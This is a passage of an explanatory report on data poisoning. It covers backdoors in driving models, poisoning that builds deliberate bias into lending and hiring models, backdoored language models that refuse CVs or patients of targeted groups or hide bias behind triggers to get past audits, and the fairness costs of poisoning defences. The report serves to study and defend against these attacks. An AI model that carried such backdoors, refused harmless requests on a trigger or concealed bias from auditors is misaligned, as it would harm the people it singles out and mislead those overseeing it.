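Chaturvedi and colleagues also attacked a model that combines lidar with a camera. They put the trigger only in the lidar data and left the camera images unaltered. The attack still succeeded 95.9% of the time, because the poisoned samples had trained the model to give the wrong answer even when the image was normal. Extra cameras may not help if they all feed the same poisoned model, since each records the same rider in yellow.

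Separate models trained on separate data offer better protection. If a backdoor made the camera model miss a cyclist, the lidar model could still detect an obstacle. Engineers would then have to decide what the car does when the two outputs conflict, and a car that braked at every conflict would often brake when nothing was there. An attacker who poisoned both models could still defeat this protection.

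A map can expose some attacks. If it shows a stop sign at a junction, the car can use that information to stop even when its camera detects a speed limit sign instead. But a map can't show where a cyclist will be. Khan and colleagues found that 16 of the 48 studies they reviewed proposed combining sensors as a defence, often without testing whether it would work.

### Would investigators recognise sabotage?

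Companies reported 617 crashes of automated vehicles to the US road safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024, according to Khan and colleagues. The total does not show how many of these crashes, if any, involved poisoning, and a crash caused by a backdoor could look like an ordinary failure to detect a cyclist.

Crash investigators have an advantage over hospitals because the car may have recorded what its sensors received. They could replay the recording through the model with the rider's jacket in a different colour. If the planned path then avoided the rider, they would have found the cue. They would still need to know where the training data came from to show that someone had planted the cue, so the absence of a known case is only mildly reassuring.

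### People who never chose the car

A patient can ask for a radiologist rather than an AI system to read her scan, but a cyclist can avoid automated cars only by staying off the road. The cyclist bears part of the risk, even though the passenger chose the car and benefits from the journey.

Cyclists have not agreed to the risk from automated cars, but they never agreed to the risk from human drivers either, so the lack of consent cannot be the whole objection. They also benefit if automated cars make fewer mistakes than human drivers, which affects whether it is fair to impose the risk on them. But they have less influence than passengers over how safe the cars are, because a buyer who worries about passengers can choose another make, and cyclists are not the company's customers.

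Victims might be able to do little to protect themselves if a backdoor is triggered by a rider wearing yellow. An attacker who relies on a marked stop sign has to mark the sign, but a courier could set off this backdoor just by wearing a yellow company uniform. The courier might even have chosen yellow to be easier to see.

### One mistake in every car

Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately. Suppose 100,000 drivers each have a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious crash on any given day. Together they will average ten crashes a day, and if the crashes are independent, a day with more than 25 will happen about once in 150 years.

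A backdoor in a driving model shared by 100,000 cars might cause no crashes for years. If yellow clothing were the trigger and a delivery company then put its riders in yellow, cars all over the city would fail to avoid them on the same morning. Even if these cars crashed as often as human drivers in the long run, emergency services that can handle ten crashes a day might not cope with hundreds at once.

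One advantage of a shared model is that a single update can repair every car, whereas 100,000 careless drivers can't all be corrected at once. But the developer first has to identify the fault and have a sound model to install. When Liao and colleagues retrained a poisoned lane detector on clean data, the attack's success rate fell only from 74.2% to 63.7%. A developer whose model remained that vulnerable after retraining might have to take the whole fleet off the road.

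### Is it enough for a fleet to be safer on average?

A defender of automated cars can argue that we should choose whichever kills fewer people, an automated fleet or human drivers, after allowing for sabotage. The table gives made-up yearly deaths for a city where nobody has yet sabotaged the fleet.

| People killed | Human drivers | Automated fleet |
|---|---|---|
| In cars | 70 | 20 |
| On foot | 20 | 10 |
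| On bicycles | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

If a successful attack would kill 500 more people and has probability p in a given year, the fleet's expected death toll for that year is 50 + 500p, which is below 100 as long as p is less than 10%. On these figures, the mere possibility of sabotage is not a good reason to keep human drivers.

The estimate of p is the weak point. A dormant backdoor causes no deaths, so years of safe driving are poor evidence that a fleet does not have one. An estimate would have to rest on how well the developer protects and checks its training data, which outsiders can seldom see.

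Another objection is that the average doesn't show who is exposed to the risk. In the table, total deaths halve and most of the benefit goes to people in cars, but twice as many cyclists die.

One reply is that the same people are sometimes passengers and sometimes cyclists. Someone who did not know which they would be tomorrow would choose the fleet, because it halves the total. This is a reasonable answer to a person who drives all week and cycles on Sundays, but it is much less convincing to a courier who cycles all day and rarely travels by car.

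A better reply for the defender is that going back to human drivers would save ten cyclists a year but lead to the deaths of 60 other people, including ten pedestrians who did not choose the cars either. Anyone who objects to sacrificing individuals for the sake of an average has to consider those 60 people too.

That reply defeats the case for a ban, but the city need not accept the extra cyclist deaths. It could keep the fleet and require the cars to slow down near bicycles or carry a separately trained cyclist detector. If this saved the ten cyclists but added a few minutes to journeys, passengers could hardly object that their time mattered more. The same reasoning applies to sabotage: the fleet's good average is a reason to prefer it to human drivers, but it does not excuse a developer who leaves out an affordable protection against poisoning, whoever is legally liable for a crash.

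A regulator who wants to hold a fleet to this standard needs separate death rates for passengers, pedestrians and cyclists. In the made-up city, the total would show only that deaths had halved.

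## Fairness when the bias is deliberate

A poisoned lending or hiring model can turn down more people from one group while making few extra mistakes overall. Researchers have built such models since 2020, but there appears to be no documented case of an attack on a real lender or employer. Many models learn from ordinary data to treat groups unequally, which makes a deliberate attack hard to recognise. This also raises the question of whether intent matters to the people refused.

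### Measuring the gap between two groups

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans, and 500 people from an advantaged group and 500 from a disadvantaged group apply. The model approves 250 of the first group (50%) and 225 of the second (45%). The disparate impact ratio divides the disadvantaged group's approval rate by the advantaged group's:

D = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = u) / P(Ŷ = 1 | G = p)

Ŷ = 1 means a favourable decision, and G is the applicant's group, either unprivileged (u) or privileged (p). The bank's ratio is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90.

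Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. US agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, adopted this rule of thumb in 1978 for hiring and promotion, and researchers now apply it to many other decisions. The ratio alone can neither prove discrimination nor rule it out.

Suppose someone poisons the bank's training data, and the retrained model approves 270 advantaged and 200 disadvantaged applicants. The approval rates are now 54% and 40%, a ratio of 0.74, which fails the rule. The attack needed to change only 45 of the 1,000 decisions to cause this.

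Those 45 changes lower accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points, and possibly by much less, because some of them may correct mistakes the clean model made. If 22 changes corrected a mistake and 23 created one, accuracy would fall by just 0.1 points.

The demographic parity difference subtracts one approval rate from the other instead of dividing:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = u) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = p)

The statistical parity difference is 0 when both groups have the same approval rate and −1 when the model approves every advantaged applicant and no disadvantaged one. At the bank, it moves from −0.05 to −0.14.

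Neither measure depends on who would repay. The average odds difference does, because it compares the model's mistakes in the two groups. The true positive rate (TPR) is the model's approval rate among people who would repay, and the false positive rate (FPR) is its approval rate among people who would default.

Average odds difference = ½[(FPR_u − FPR_p) + (TPR_u − TPR_p)]

Again, 0 means equal treatment and −1 is the worst case for the disadvantaged group. Suppose the clean model was perfect, so the 250 advantaged and 225 disadvantaged applicants it approved were exactly those who would repay. After the attack, the model also approves 20 of the 250 advantaged applicants who would default (8%). It approves only 200 of the 225 disadvantaged applicants who would repay (89%).

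| Measure | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Demographic parity difference | −0.05 | −0.14 |
| Average odds difference | 0 | −0.10 |

The clean model is fair by the third measure but not quite by the first two, because slightly fewer people in the disadvantaged group would repay. Someone who thinks past injustice caused that difference may prefer the first two measures, while a lender who cares only about repayment will prefer the third.

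If the bank treated both groups alike, a gap as large as the clean model's would still turn up by chance about one time in nine, but a gap as large as the poisoned model's would turn up only about once in 100,000. At a branch with a tenth as many applicants, the poisoned model would approve 27 of 50 applicants in one group and 20 of 50 in the other. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six, so the branch could not tell that anything was wrong.

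### The first attacks on fairness

*Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) was the first paper to describe poisoning designed to widen the gap between groups while keeping overall accuracy steady. The method has two nested calculations. The inner one trains a model in the ordinary way on data that includes a planted record. The outer one measures how unequally that model treats the two groups on separate, clean data, then adjusts the planted record to increase the inequality. The two calculations repeat until further adjustments make almost no difference.

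The attacker tries to maximise this score:

L = Σ_u ℓ + λ Σ_p ℓ

Here ℓ is the model's error for one person, measured as if the correct decision were to approve every disadvantaged person and refuse every advantaged one. A high total therefore means that the model tends to refuse disadvantaged people and approve advantaged ones. The constant λ stops the larger group from dominating the total.

The researchers tested the attack on the records of 6,167 people in the criminal justice system of Broward County, Florida. The models predicted whether each person would be arrested again within two years. As the share of planted records grew, the predictions became more unequal, with a smaller effect on accuracy. The results were steady when the attacker knew the model and its training data, but when the attacker had to practise on a substitute model, they became erratic once planted records exceeded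 about 20%, and accuracy sometimes fell enough to reveal the attack.

For comparison, Solans and colleagues ran an attack designed only to reduce accuracy, and it damaged fairness much less. They also designed planted records for logistic regression, a simple type of model, and used them to train five other types. The attack worked well on three of these but was weaker on decision trees and random forests, which classify people through a series of yes-or-no questions.

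In tests on artificial data, the attack did more damage when the two groups already differed a lot. In these tests, disadvantaged people who deserved a favourable decision were refused less often than before. The gap still grew because the model gave favourable decisions to many more people in the advantaged group who did not deserve them. In the Florida records, the attack also hurt the disadvantaged group directly.

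Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020) introduced two types of attack in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*. One, the "influence attack", maximises the combined score ℓ_acc + λℓ_fairness. The first term rises as the model makes more errors, and the second rises as its decisions depend more closely on group membership. The attacker can raise λ to give more weight to unfairness.

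In the "anchoring attack", which needs no such score, the attacker picks a real person and plants similar records from the same group with the opposite outcome. In a credit dataset, for example, the attacker could plant near-copies of the record of a woman with good credit and label them as bad risks. The model then learns to classify similar women as bad risks.

Mehrabi and colleagues tested both attacks on German credit records, the Florida data and a survey of drug use, with gender as the protected characteristic. The influence attack damaged fairness the most, while the anchoring attack was subtler and faster to run. An attack aimed only at accuracy again had little effect on fairness.

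These early experiments used small tables of data and simple models. In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) used the same three datasets to test an attack that also works on decision trees. When they planted as many records as the dataset already contained, the gap between men's and women's rates of favourable decisions from a tree grew by 58 to 78 percentage points. Older anchoring attacks with the same number of planted records barely widened the gap and often narrowed it.

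Chan and Tong also proved that with enough planted records, an attacker can make naive Bayes, a simple type of model, decide by group alone. In the planted records, everyone in one group has a good outcome, everyone in the other has a bad one, and the remaining details are random. Once these records far outnumber the real ones, only group membership still predicts the outcome.

But accuracy fell by 20 to 31 points for the decision trees, and by 4 to 42 points across all the models and datasets, as one would expect with such large gaps. To widen the bank's gap by 64 points, an attacker would have to change at least 320 of the 1,000 decisions, and somebody would notice the bad loans. The claim that accuracy holds up is believable for an attack that changes 45 decisions, which is also the kind most likely to pass for ordinary bias.

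### Language models in hiring and advice

Some hiring systems have a language model summarise each CV and then score the summary. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) describes an attack on the summarising step. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. The researchers used the same kind of training to make models refuse harmless requests.

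After researchers poisoned 1% of its fine-tuning data, a CV-screening model often refused to summarise the CVs of Stanford University graduates. A refusal lists no qualifications, so it scores badly. The system rejected 27% of 100 suitable Stanford graduates, but 2% when the researchers changed only the university's name on each CV. The selection rates of 73% and 98% give a disparate impact ratio of 0.74, the same as in the bank poisoning case.

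A method that targets Stanford graduates could presumably also shut out graduates of a women's college. Stanford graduates are not a protected group and are generally not disadvantaged, but a university's name can reveal a person's sex, race or religion.

In a second test, a medical chatbot refused 23% of questions from patients whose profiles listed their ethnicity as South Asian. It refused very few of the same 100 questions when the profiles listed other ethnicities. A patient would see the refusal but would have no way of knowing that other people got an answer.

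In Al Mamun and colleagues' experiments on older open models, further training weakened the effect of the poisoning without removing it. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples about cricket, one poisoned model still refused 19% to 27% of requests about the groups targeted by the poisoning.

A chatbot can also discriminate without being told which group a user belongs to. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) used African American English as a trigger. They fine-tuned small models on data that included prompts in this dialect paired with abusive, stereotyped replies, then compared the models' answers to equivalent prompts in the dialect and in standard English.

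When 200 of about 4,200 training examples were poisoned, the replies of a model with 3 billion parameters had an average toxicity score of 35.07 for prompts in the dialect and 4.47 for prompts in standard English. The dialect itself is the trigger, so people who use it activate the trigger just by writing as they normally do. Some replies with low toxicity scores still contained racial stereotypes, so a filter that looks for insults would have missed them.

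The results were erratic, however. With 15,000 clean examples, the larger model's score for the dialect was 16.58 after 50 poisoned examples but only 2.43 after 200, which is lower than its score without poisoning. Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models are more susceptible, but their smaller model scored 66.1 in the test with 200 poisoned examples, so the evidence for that trend is poor.

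A model can also pass a fairness audit if its bias appears only with a trigger that the auditors don't know. In *Anchoring Bias*, Luo and Shu (2026) planted a backdoor like this in models that answer questions about pictures. They assumed an attacker who builds the model and poisons 10% of its training data before offering it to others.

After two rounds of further training on new data, one model's accuracy on ordinary skin images differed between men and women by less than 1.5 percentage points. When the researchers added the trigger, a pattern over the image and extra text in the question, the gap grew to 28 to 33 points. Accuracy for women fell to between 61% and 65%, while accuracy for men stayed above 92%. By this stage, the gaps from two earlier fairness backdoors had shrunk to 6 to 10 points.

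The backdoor was less well hidden before the further training, when the gap on ordinary images was over 8 points and a careful buyer might have asked why. Luo and Shu tested medical images and faces, and none of these language-model experiments dealt with loans.

A model's own builder may also plant a bias in it. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) studied builders who share a model that is slanted on a chosen topic, such as a politician or a company. In more than 1,000 evaluations, they found it easier to make models hostile to a topic than favourable to it. They could remove the slant only by making the model much less useful or by using a lot of computing power. These builders plant bias deliberately, but they are not strictly poisoners, because nobody is working against their purposes.

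### Is it worse if somebody meant it?

Suppose two banks use models that each approve 54% of advantaged applicants and 40% of disadvantaged ones, and neither bank knows that anything is wrong. The first bank's model was trained on decades of decisions by loan officers who were harder on the disadvantaged group. The second bank's model was fair until a stranger who despises that group poisoned its training data.

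The stranger's act seems worse than anything the first bank's current staff have done. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes remarked that even a dog can tell being kicked from being stumbled over. The stranger wanted the refusals and would have tried again if his attempt had failed. His aim matters, and not just the fact that he acted deliberately, since the technician who secretly helped deaf applicants also acted deliberately.

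However, the comparison may understate how much the first bank is to blame. If its loan officers refused people out of the same contempt, the model continues their deliberate discrimination after they have retired. The managers would also lose much of their excuse if they saw the approval rates and did nothing, because they would be knowingly allowing the refusals even if they didn't intend them.

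It is harder to show that the second bank's applicants are worse off. A baker who would have repaid her loan, but cannot open her shop because the model refused her, loses the same shop at either bank. One could reply that being singled out is a separate injury, which she suffers even if she never learns about it, as the sleeper in the roulette example does. This is a good reason to think the stranger has wronged her in a way that nobody at the first bank has, at least if its loan officers were careless and not malicious. It gives her a complaint against him as well as the one against the bank.

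A loan applicant rejected because of a biased model has the same complaint against the bank whether the bias was deliberate or accidental. The bank refused her for reasons that had nothing to do with whether she would repay, so it owes her a new decision based on how likely she is to repay. Similarly, a hospital that gives a patient the wrong blood must treat him at once, whether a saboteur or a tired clerk switched the labels.

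The second bank might object that it is also a victim, and that it is unfair to ask as much of it as of a bank that knowingly trained its model on skewed records. That is a fair point about blame, and perhaps about who should ultimately bear the cost, but it doesn't justify leaving the baker's application rejected.

If victims of bias are owed the same whether or not it was deliberate, removing the poison may not be enough. In the first example, removing it would bring the ratio back from 0.74 to 0.90, which still leaves a gap of five percentage points. If that gap also has no good justification, the people it shuts out have the same claim to a new decision as the 25 whom the attacker shut out. A bank that reopened only those 25 files would treat the others worse merely because no attacker caused their exclusion.

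Even if sabotage and inherited bias affect equal numbers of applicants today, those numbers may not stay equal. The stranger can attack again after the bank repairs its model, whereas old records don't adapt to a repair. But an applicant refused by one sabotaged bank can try another, while she may be refused everywhere if every bank in town trained its model on similar records. Inherited bias can therefore do more harm than sabotage, even when nobody alive intends it.

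### Where the law draws the line

US employment law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic, and a worker who alleges it generally has to prove intent. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral excludes one group more than another and the employer cannot show that the job requires the rule.

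The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for jobs that people without these qualifications were already doing well. The requirements excluded Black workers at a higher rate, and the workers did not have to prove that the company intended this.

Discrimination caused by a poisoned hiring model is hard to classify as either disparate treatment, which requires intent, or disparate impact. The poisoner intends to discriminate but may not employ anyone, while the employer rejects the applicants without intending to discriminate. An applicant might therefore have to argue disparate impact against the employer, even though she is the victim of deliberate discrimination.

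The legal position may differ if the poisoner is a manager at the company. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a case about discrimination against a military reservist, the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor causes a dismissal, even if the person who makes the final decision is not biased.

Proof of intent has mattered more to applicants since April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. Workers can still sue under the employment statute, but they can expect less help from the government.

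*PopResume* (2026), which introduces a collection of CVs for testing hiring models, separates gaps between groups that come from job-relevant qualifications, which the law permits, from those that come from stand-ins for a protected characteristic, which it does not. An attacker could exploit cases where it is unclear which kind a gap is. For example, they could plant records in which people with a career break perform badly. More women than men take such breaks, but a reviewer might accept continuous experience as a real qualification and see nothing to investigate.

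### Bias that nobody thinks to investigate

When an attacker copies a familiar inequality, the resulting bias has a plausible innocent explanation. Suppose attackers have sabotaged 100 of 10,000 lending models, and 30% of the other 9,900 are biased against a certain minority because of their ordinary training data. If all the attackers target that minority, 3,070 models will show the bias but only 100 of them (about 3%) will be sabotaged, so an investigator who assumes that any one of these cases is innocent will nearly always be right.

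If the attackers had instead targeted left-handed people, whom perhaps one ordinary model in 1,000 disfavours, about 110 models would show the bias, and 91% of those would have been sabotaged. Anyone who found such a bias would suspect an attack. Groups that already suffer discrimination are therefore the safest for attackers to target, and tests on artificial data by Solans and colleagues suggest that these groups may also be the easiest to harm.

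Abtahi and colleagues imagine a hospital network whose poisoned system misses early lung cancers in certain groups. Staff are not alarmed, because those groups already get worse care. The dialect experiment shows how an attack could blend in this way outside a hypothetical. Before any poisoning, the larger model's replies already scored 5.30 for toxicity when the prompt was in African American English and 0.80 when it was in standard English, so someone who came across the poisoned model could easily have mistaken it for a bad case of a known problem.

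Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*, point out that methods for making models fairer are often designed for unfairness that comes from unbalanced data, not from an adversary. In their test of a model trained jointly by several organisations, a single malicious participant made the model less fair while its accuracy held steady.

Ordinary updates can also cause a sudden change in the gap, so such a change doesn't show that the bias is deliberate. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models on 24,024 pairs of job applications each and found that the direction of racial bias had reversed between older and newer models. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) traces such effects to the later training that teaches models to follow instructions and human preferences. This training made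 models much more sensitive to candidates' demographics, so that they favoured women and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. An employer who switches to a new model could therefore see a large shift that nobody planned.

Even a very low selection-rate ratio may come from the test rather than the model. *Beyond the Name* (2026) examined audits that show a language model two CVs and force it to choose one. Across 41,717 comparisons, this format produced a ratio of 0.39, which reflected the order and layout of the options rather than real bias.

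To find the cause, the bank could retrain its model several times, leaving out a different supplier's records each time. If approvals returned to 250 and 225 without one broker's records, those records would be the cause. The broker might still be honest. A broker who happened to deal with disadvantaged borrowers during a recession would also have submitted records of many defaults, so the bank would also need to know where the records came from.

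Applicants should not have to wait while a bank finds out whether the bias against them was deliberate. Disguising deliberate bias as ordinary bias protects an attacker only as long as people leave ordinary bias uncorrected. If the bank corrected every large gap between groups that it could not justify, whatever the cause, an attacker would gain much less from the disguise.

The cause of the bias still affects which repair will work. A common remedy for inherited bias is to collect more records from the group the model treats badly, but more records from the poisoned source may widen the gap. Adjusting the model until both groups have similar approval rates on ordinary applications could leave a backdoor in place.

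Some attackers may want people to discover the bias. Mehrabi and colleagues suggest that someone could poison a government agency's model to make it look unfair and damage the agency's reputation. An honest audit that revealed the bias would then help the attacker. But an agency whose bias was its own fault could also claim sabotage, and outsiders could not check that claim without good records of the training data. In either case, the agency should reconsider the people its model turned down before it settles who was to blame.

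## Who pays for the defences

Developers can defend a model by discarding unusual training records, limiting how much any one record affects it, or giving less weight to contributors whose data looks unusual. These defences work because poisoned records are often unusual. But records from small groups are often unusual too, so a defence that makes a model safer for most people can also make it less accurate for those groups.

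### Discarding unusual records

Suppose a bank has 100,000 loan records, 5,000 of them from a minority group. To remove possible poison, it drops the 2,000 most unusual records, 800 of them from the minority group. That group loses 16% of its records, while everyone else loses 1.3% (1,200 of 95,000).

The filter drops the least typical records, which can do more damage than dropping those 800 at random. Random removal would increase the margin of error in an average for the minority by only about 9%, because that margin depends on the square root of the number of records. But if some minority borrowers live on income from several small jobs, the filter may remove the records of most who repaid their loans, leaving the model little evidence that such people repay.

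A basic filter calculates the centre of each category, such as "repaid", and drops the records farthest from it. Most records come from the majority, so the centre lies closer to them than to minority records. Poison can also move the centre. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) reports that, in tests on telling handwritten 1s from 7s, an attacker with 30% poisoned data could get past the filter and raise the error rate to 40%. If the filter had known the true centres, the error rate would have been at most 7%.

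In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how a more advanced filter affects a small group. They trained models to sort photographs of celebrities into blond and not blond, and only 0.9% of the photographs showed blond men. They planted a backdoor with 1% poisoned data, then applied a filter that removes examples whose effect on the model's parameters is unlike that of any other example. They compared this filter with a version that always kept the blond men. The table shows accuracy for the group the model classified least accurately, averaged over three runs.

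| Share of the pictures used | Blond men kept | Ordinary filter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.8% | 40.5% |
| 20% | 52.3% | 43.1% |
| 50% | 50.3% | 46.4% |
| 100% | 45.9% | 43.6% |

In the main experiment, which used 10% of the pictures, both versions stopped the attack almost completely and had an overall accuracy of about 94%. A developer who looked only at those figures would have missed the 14-point loss.

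The loss shrank as the data grew, and with all the pictures it was too small to distinguish from chance. The table also compares one filter with another, rather than with no defence. In a separate test with a different attack, models trained on all the pictures without a filter scored 41% to 47% for the worst-served group, about the same as the filtered models. Filtering may therefore do less harm than the 14-point gap suggests, at least when data is plentiful. Blond men are also only a statistical minority.

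Methods that help small groups can also make poisoning more effective. One such method trains a model, finds the examples it gets wrong, and repeats them many times in a second round of training. On the celebrity pictures, it picked out 96.7% of the blond men but also 99.9% of the poisoned samples. The backdoor then worked 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers stopped the method from repeating the poison.

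A search for the hardest examples can confuse poison with minority data because the model gives the labels of both a low probability. Suppose a model gives the correct label an average probability of 0.95 for the group it has learned best. If an attacker copies records from that group and reverses their labels, the model gives the planted labels a probability of only 0.05. For a minority it has learned badly, it might give the correct labels 0.4. The search will then find the poison before the minority. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues proved a general version of this for two-label problems, assuming among other things that poisoned samples are few. A filter that removed exactly the right number of examples could remove this kind of poison without removing any of the minority, but the defender rarely knows that number.

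*Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) proposes a possible remedy, which is to look for unusual records within each group. Its method removes suspicious records, retrains the model, and checks on clean data whether accuracy and fairness have improved. If the bank simply dropped the most unusual 2% of each group, the minority would lose 100 records instead of 800. But the bank would have to know who belongs to the minority, and an attacker could exploit the lower limit. If 200 of the minority's 5,000 records were poisoned, at least 100 of them would remain.

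### Limiting what one record can teach

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of a calculation. Its original purpose was to stop outsiders from learning whose records a model was trained on, but it also restricts what a poisoned record can do. Abtahi and colleagues recommend it, among other defences, for hospitals.

Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

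P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The smaller ε is, the less difference one record can make, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, one poisoned record can multiply the probability of a bad result by at most about 2.7. Ten records could multiply it by up to about 22,000, so the formal guarantee gives almost no protection against an attacker with hundreds of poisoned records. Any protection against such an attacker has to come from how the method works in practice.

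At each training step, each example in a small batch produces a correction to the model's parameters. The usual method shortens any correction above a fixed length, adds the corrections together and mixes in random noise. Shortening removes little from the small corrections produced by examples the model already handles well, but a lot from the large ones produced by a group it has not yet learned. If the batch contains only a few examples from that group, the noise can obscure what is left of their corrections.

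Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed this with handwritten digits. They cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500, which left two or three in each batch of 256. Early in ordinary training, the average correction had a length of 12 for the 8s and less than 3 for other digits. Private training capped the length of every correction at 1.

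Differential privacy cut the share of 8s the model recognised from 97% to 77%, but the share of 2s, which were still plentiful, fell only from 99% to 98%. Shortening the corrections without adding noise gave 93% for the 8s, so most of the loss came from combining the two steps. When a model judged the mood of tweets, differential privacy also reduced accuracy much more for African American English (1,000 tweets) than for standard English (60,000).

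Small groups don't always fare worse, however. In the same study, a model that classified animals still did well on reptiles, although it had seen relatively few. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports one test in which accuracy fell by 7 percentage points for well-represented categories and by 68 for a rare one. But on two other datasets, including one on income in which women were the smaller group, the minority did not always lose more accuracy.

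Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, divided people by group and by the decision they should have received. In one test on a bank's marketing records, accuracy for people who should have received the favourable decision fell by 55 percentage points in the disadvantaged age group and 43 in the advantaged one. It ended below 5% in both groups, so the model gave almost everyone the unfavourable decision. Accuracy for people who should have received the unfavourable decision rose by 14 points in the disadvantaged group and 3 in the advantaged one.

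A model like this can look fair. For example, a bank that refuses every applicant has no gap in approval rates between groups. Suleymanov and colleagues warn that apparent gains in fairness under differential privacy often reflect worse results for every group. Anyone checking the effect of this defence therefore needs the accuracy for each group as well as the gap between them.

The people who lose accuracy may also get less protection. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) calculates a separate ε for each person, with a higher ε meaning weaker privacy. In a test on faces, the average ε was 35% higher for the group with the lowest accuracy than for the group with the highest. *Taming the Triangle* (2023), a survey, cites evidence that accuracy losses are less uneven with another method, PATE, in which models trained on separate parts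 of the data vote on each answer.

### Discounting unusual contributors

In federated learning, several institutions train a shared model without pooling their records. A hospital, for example, trains a copy of the model on its own patients' records and sends only the resulting parameter changes, called an update, to a central server. The server combines the updates from all the institutions and sends back the improved model. This keeps the records private, but the server cannot inspect the data behind a suspicious update.

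Suppose nine city hospitals propose raising a parameter by 1, while a rural hospital, whose patients often have a disease rare in cities, proposes 5. An ordinary average gives 1.4. If a saboteur sent 5,000 instead of 5, the average would rise to about 501. To prevent this, the server might use the median, the middle value, which is 1 in both cases. The saboteur then achieves nothing, but the rural hospital also has no more effect than if it had agreed with the others.

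Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested this defence with 100 simulated participants. Using the median left overall accuracy unchanged but lowered accuracy for the worst-served group by 23.7 points. Another defence, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging, lowered that group's accuracy by 45.7 points and overall accuracy by 10.6. The results varied a lot between runs, but accuracy fell far more for the worst-served group than overall in every setting tested.

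According to *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), recent evidence favours excluding suspicious participants first and then combining the remaining updates in a way that resists outliers. The rural hospital could be excluded at the first step or, if it is kept, have its update discounted at the second. The attacker may get past both steps, because some attackers deliberately keep their updates close to everyone else's. Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025) warn that when participants' data differ, defences often flag honest outliers as malicious and let carefully made malicious updates through.

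Checking for outliers within each group is harder in federated learning. Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023) point out in *FedVal* that traditional remedies for group bias need central access to the data, which a federated system does not have. In *Fair detection of poisoning attacks in federated learning*, Khandpur Singh, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2020) designed a method for judging the updates themselves that aims to avoid excluding diverse participants. On one dataset, it produced more accurate models than standard detection did. Domingo-Ferrer, Khandpur Singh and Blanco-Justicia later reported the same advantage on three datasets.

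The choice of method could soon affect the European Health Data Space, which Abtahi and colleagues describe as a federated system covering about 450 million patients in 27 countries. They want its detailed rules, which the European Commission must adopt by March 2027, to require aggregation that resists malicious participants. Without it, they argue, three to five compromised countries could poison a shared model. But a small country with unusual patients could face the same problem as the rural hospital, so the rules should also require separate accuracy figures for such populations.

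### Attacks on fairness and the Fairis defence

Some attacks on federated learning make the shared model unfair while keeping it accurate, so a server that checks only accuracy will not detect them. *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) describes two. EAB-FL finds parameters the model hardly needs and uses them to store the bias. The attack by Kasyap and colleagues widened the gap in favourable decisions between groups by up to 90%.

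An earlier defence, FairFed, gives a participant less weight the further its unfairness score is from the average. An attacker can therefore keep its weight by being exactly as unfair as the average. Fairis, published in August 2026, uses the score itself. Each participant k reports a number F between 0 and 1, which is the gap between two groups in the share of deserving people its model approves. The server then gives it the weight

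ω_k = (η − F_k) / Σ_j (η − F_j)

The server's operator chooses η, a number slightly above 1. If η is 1.01 and three banks report scores of 0.85, 0.22 and 0.22, the first bank's weight falls from a third to 9%, and the other two banks' weights rise to 45% each.

Trivedi and colleagues proved three guarantees, and one of the researchers checked the proofs by computer. If a participant becomes more biased while the others' scores stay the same, its weight always falls. Every participant keeps some weight, so no participant's customers disappear from the model entirely. And a biased participant can never match the weight of a perfectly fair one. The server also caps the size of each update to stop an attacker from making up for a low weight by sending a huge update.

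The guarantees assume that all participants report their scores honestly, including the attacker, who has reason to lie. Trivedi and colleagues call this assumption their sharpest limitation and suggest that participants could one day prove mathematically that they calculated their scores correctly.

They tested Fairis on credit records from Germany and Taiwan and on the income dataset, with one attacker among three participants. On the Taiwanese data, Fairis cut an attacker's weight from 33.3% to 19.8%, even though the attacker's accuracy had fallen by only about half a percentage point. But the honest participants' models remained unfair. On the income data, the honest participants' models were so unfair that the attacker's did not stand out, and Fairis gave the attacker slightly more than a third of the weight in all but the most extreme test. They have not yet compared Fairis with FairTrade,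 which contained Kasyap and colleagues' attack much better than FairFed did.

Fairis can also penalise an honest bank for having few minority customers. Suppose a model approves 80% of deserving applicants in both groups, but one bank has only ten deserving minority applicants to test it on. The gap that bank measures will average about 10 percentage points by chance alone, which reduces its weight by about 10% compared with a score of 0. A bank with 1,000 such applicants would lose only about 1%.

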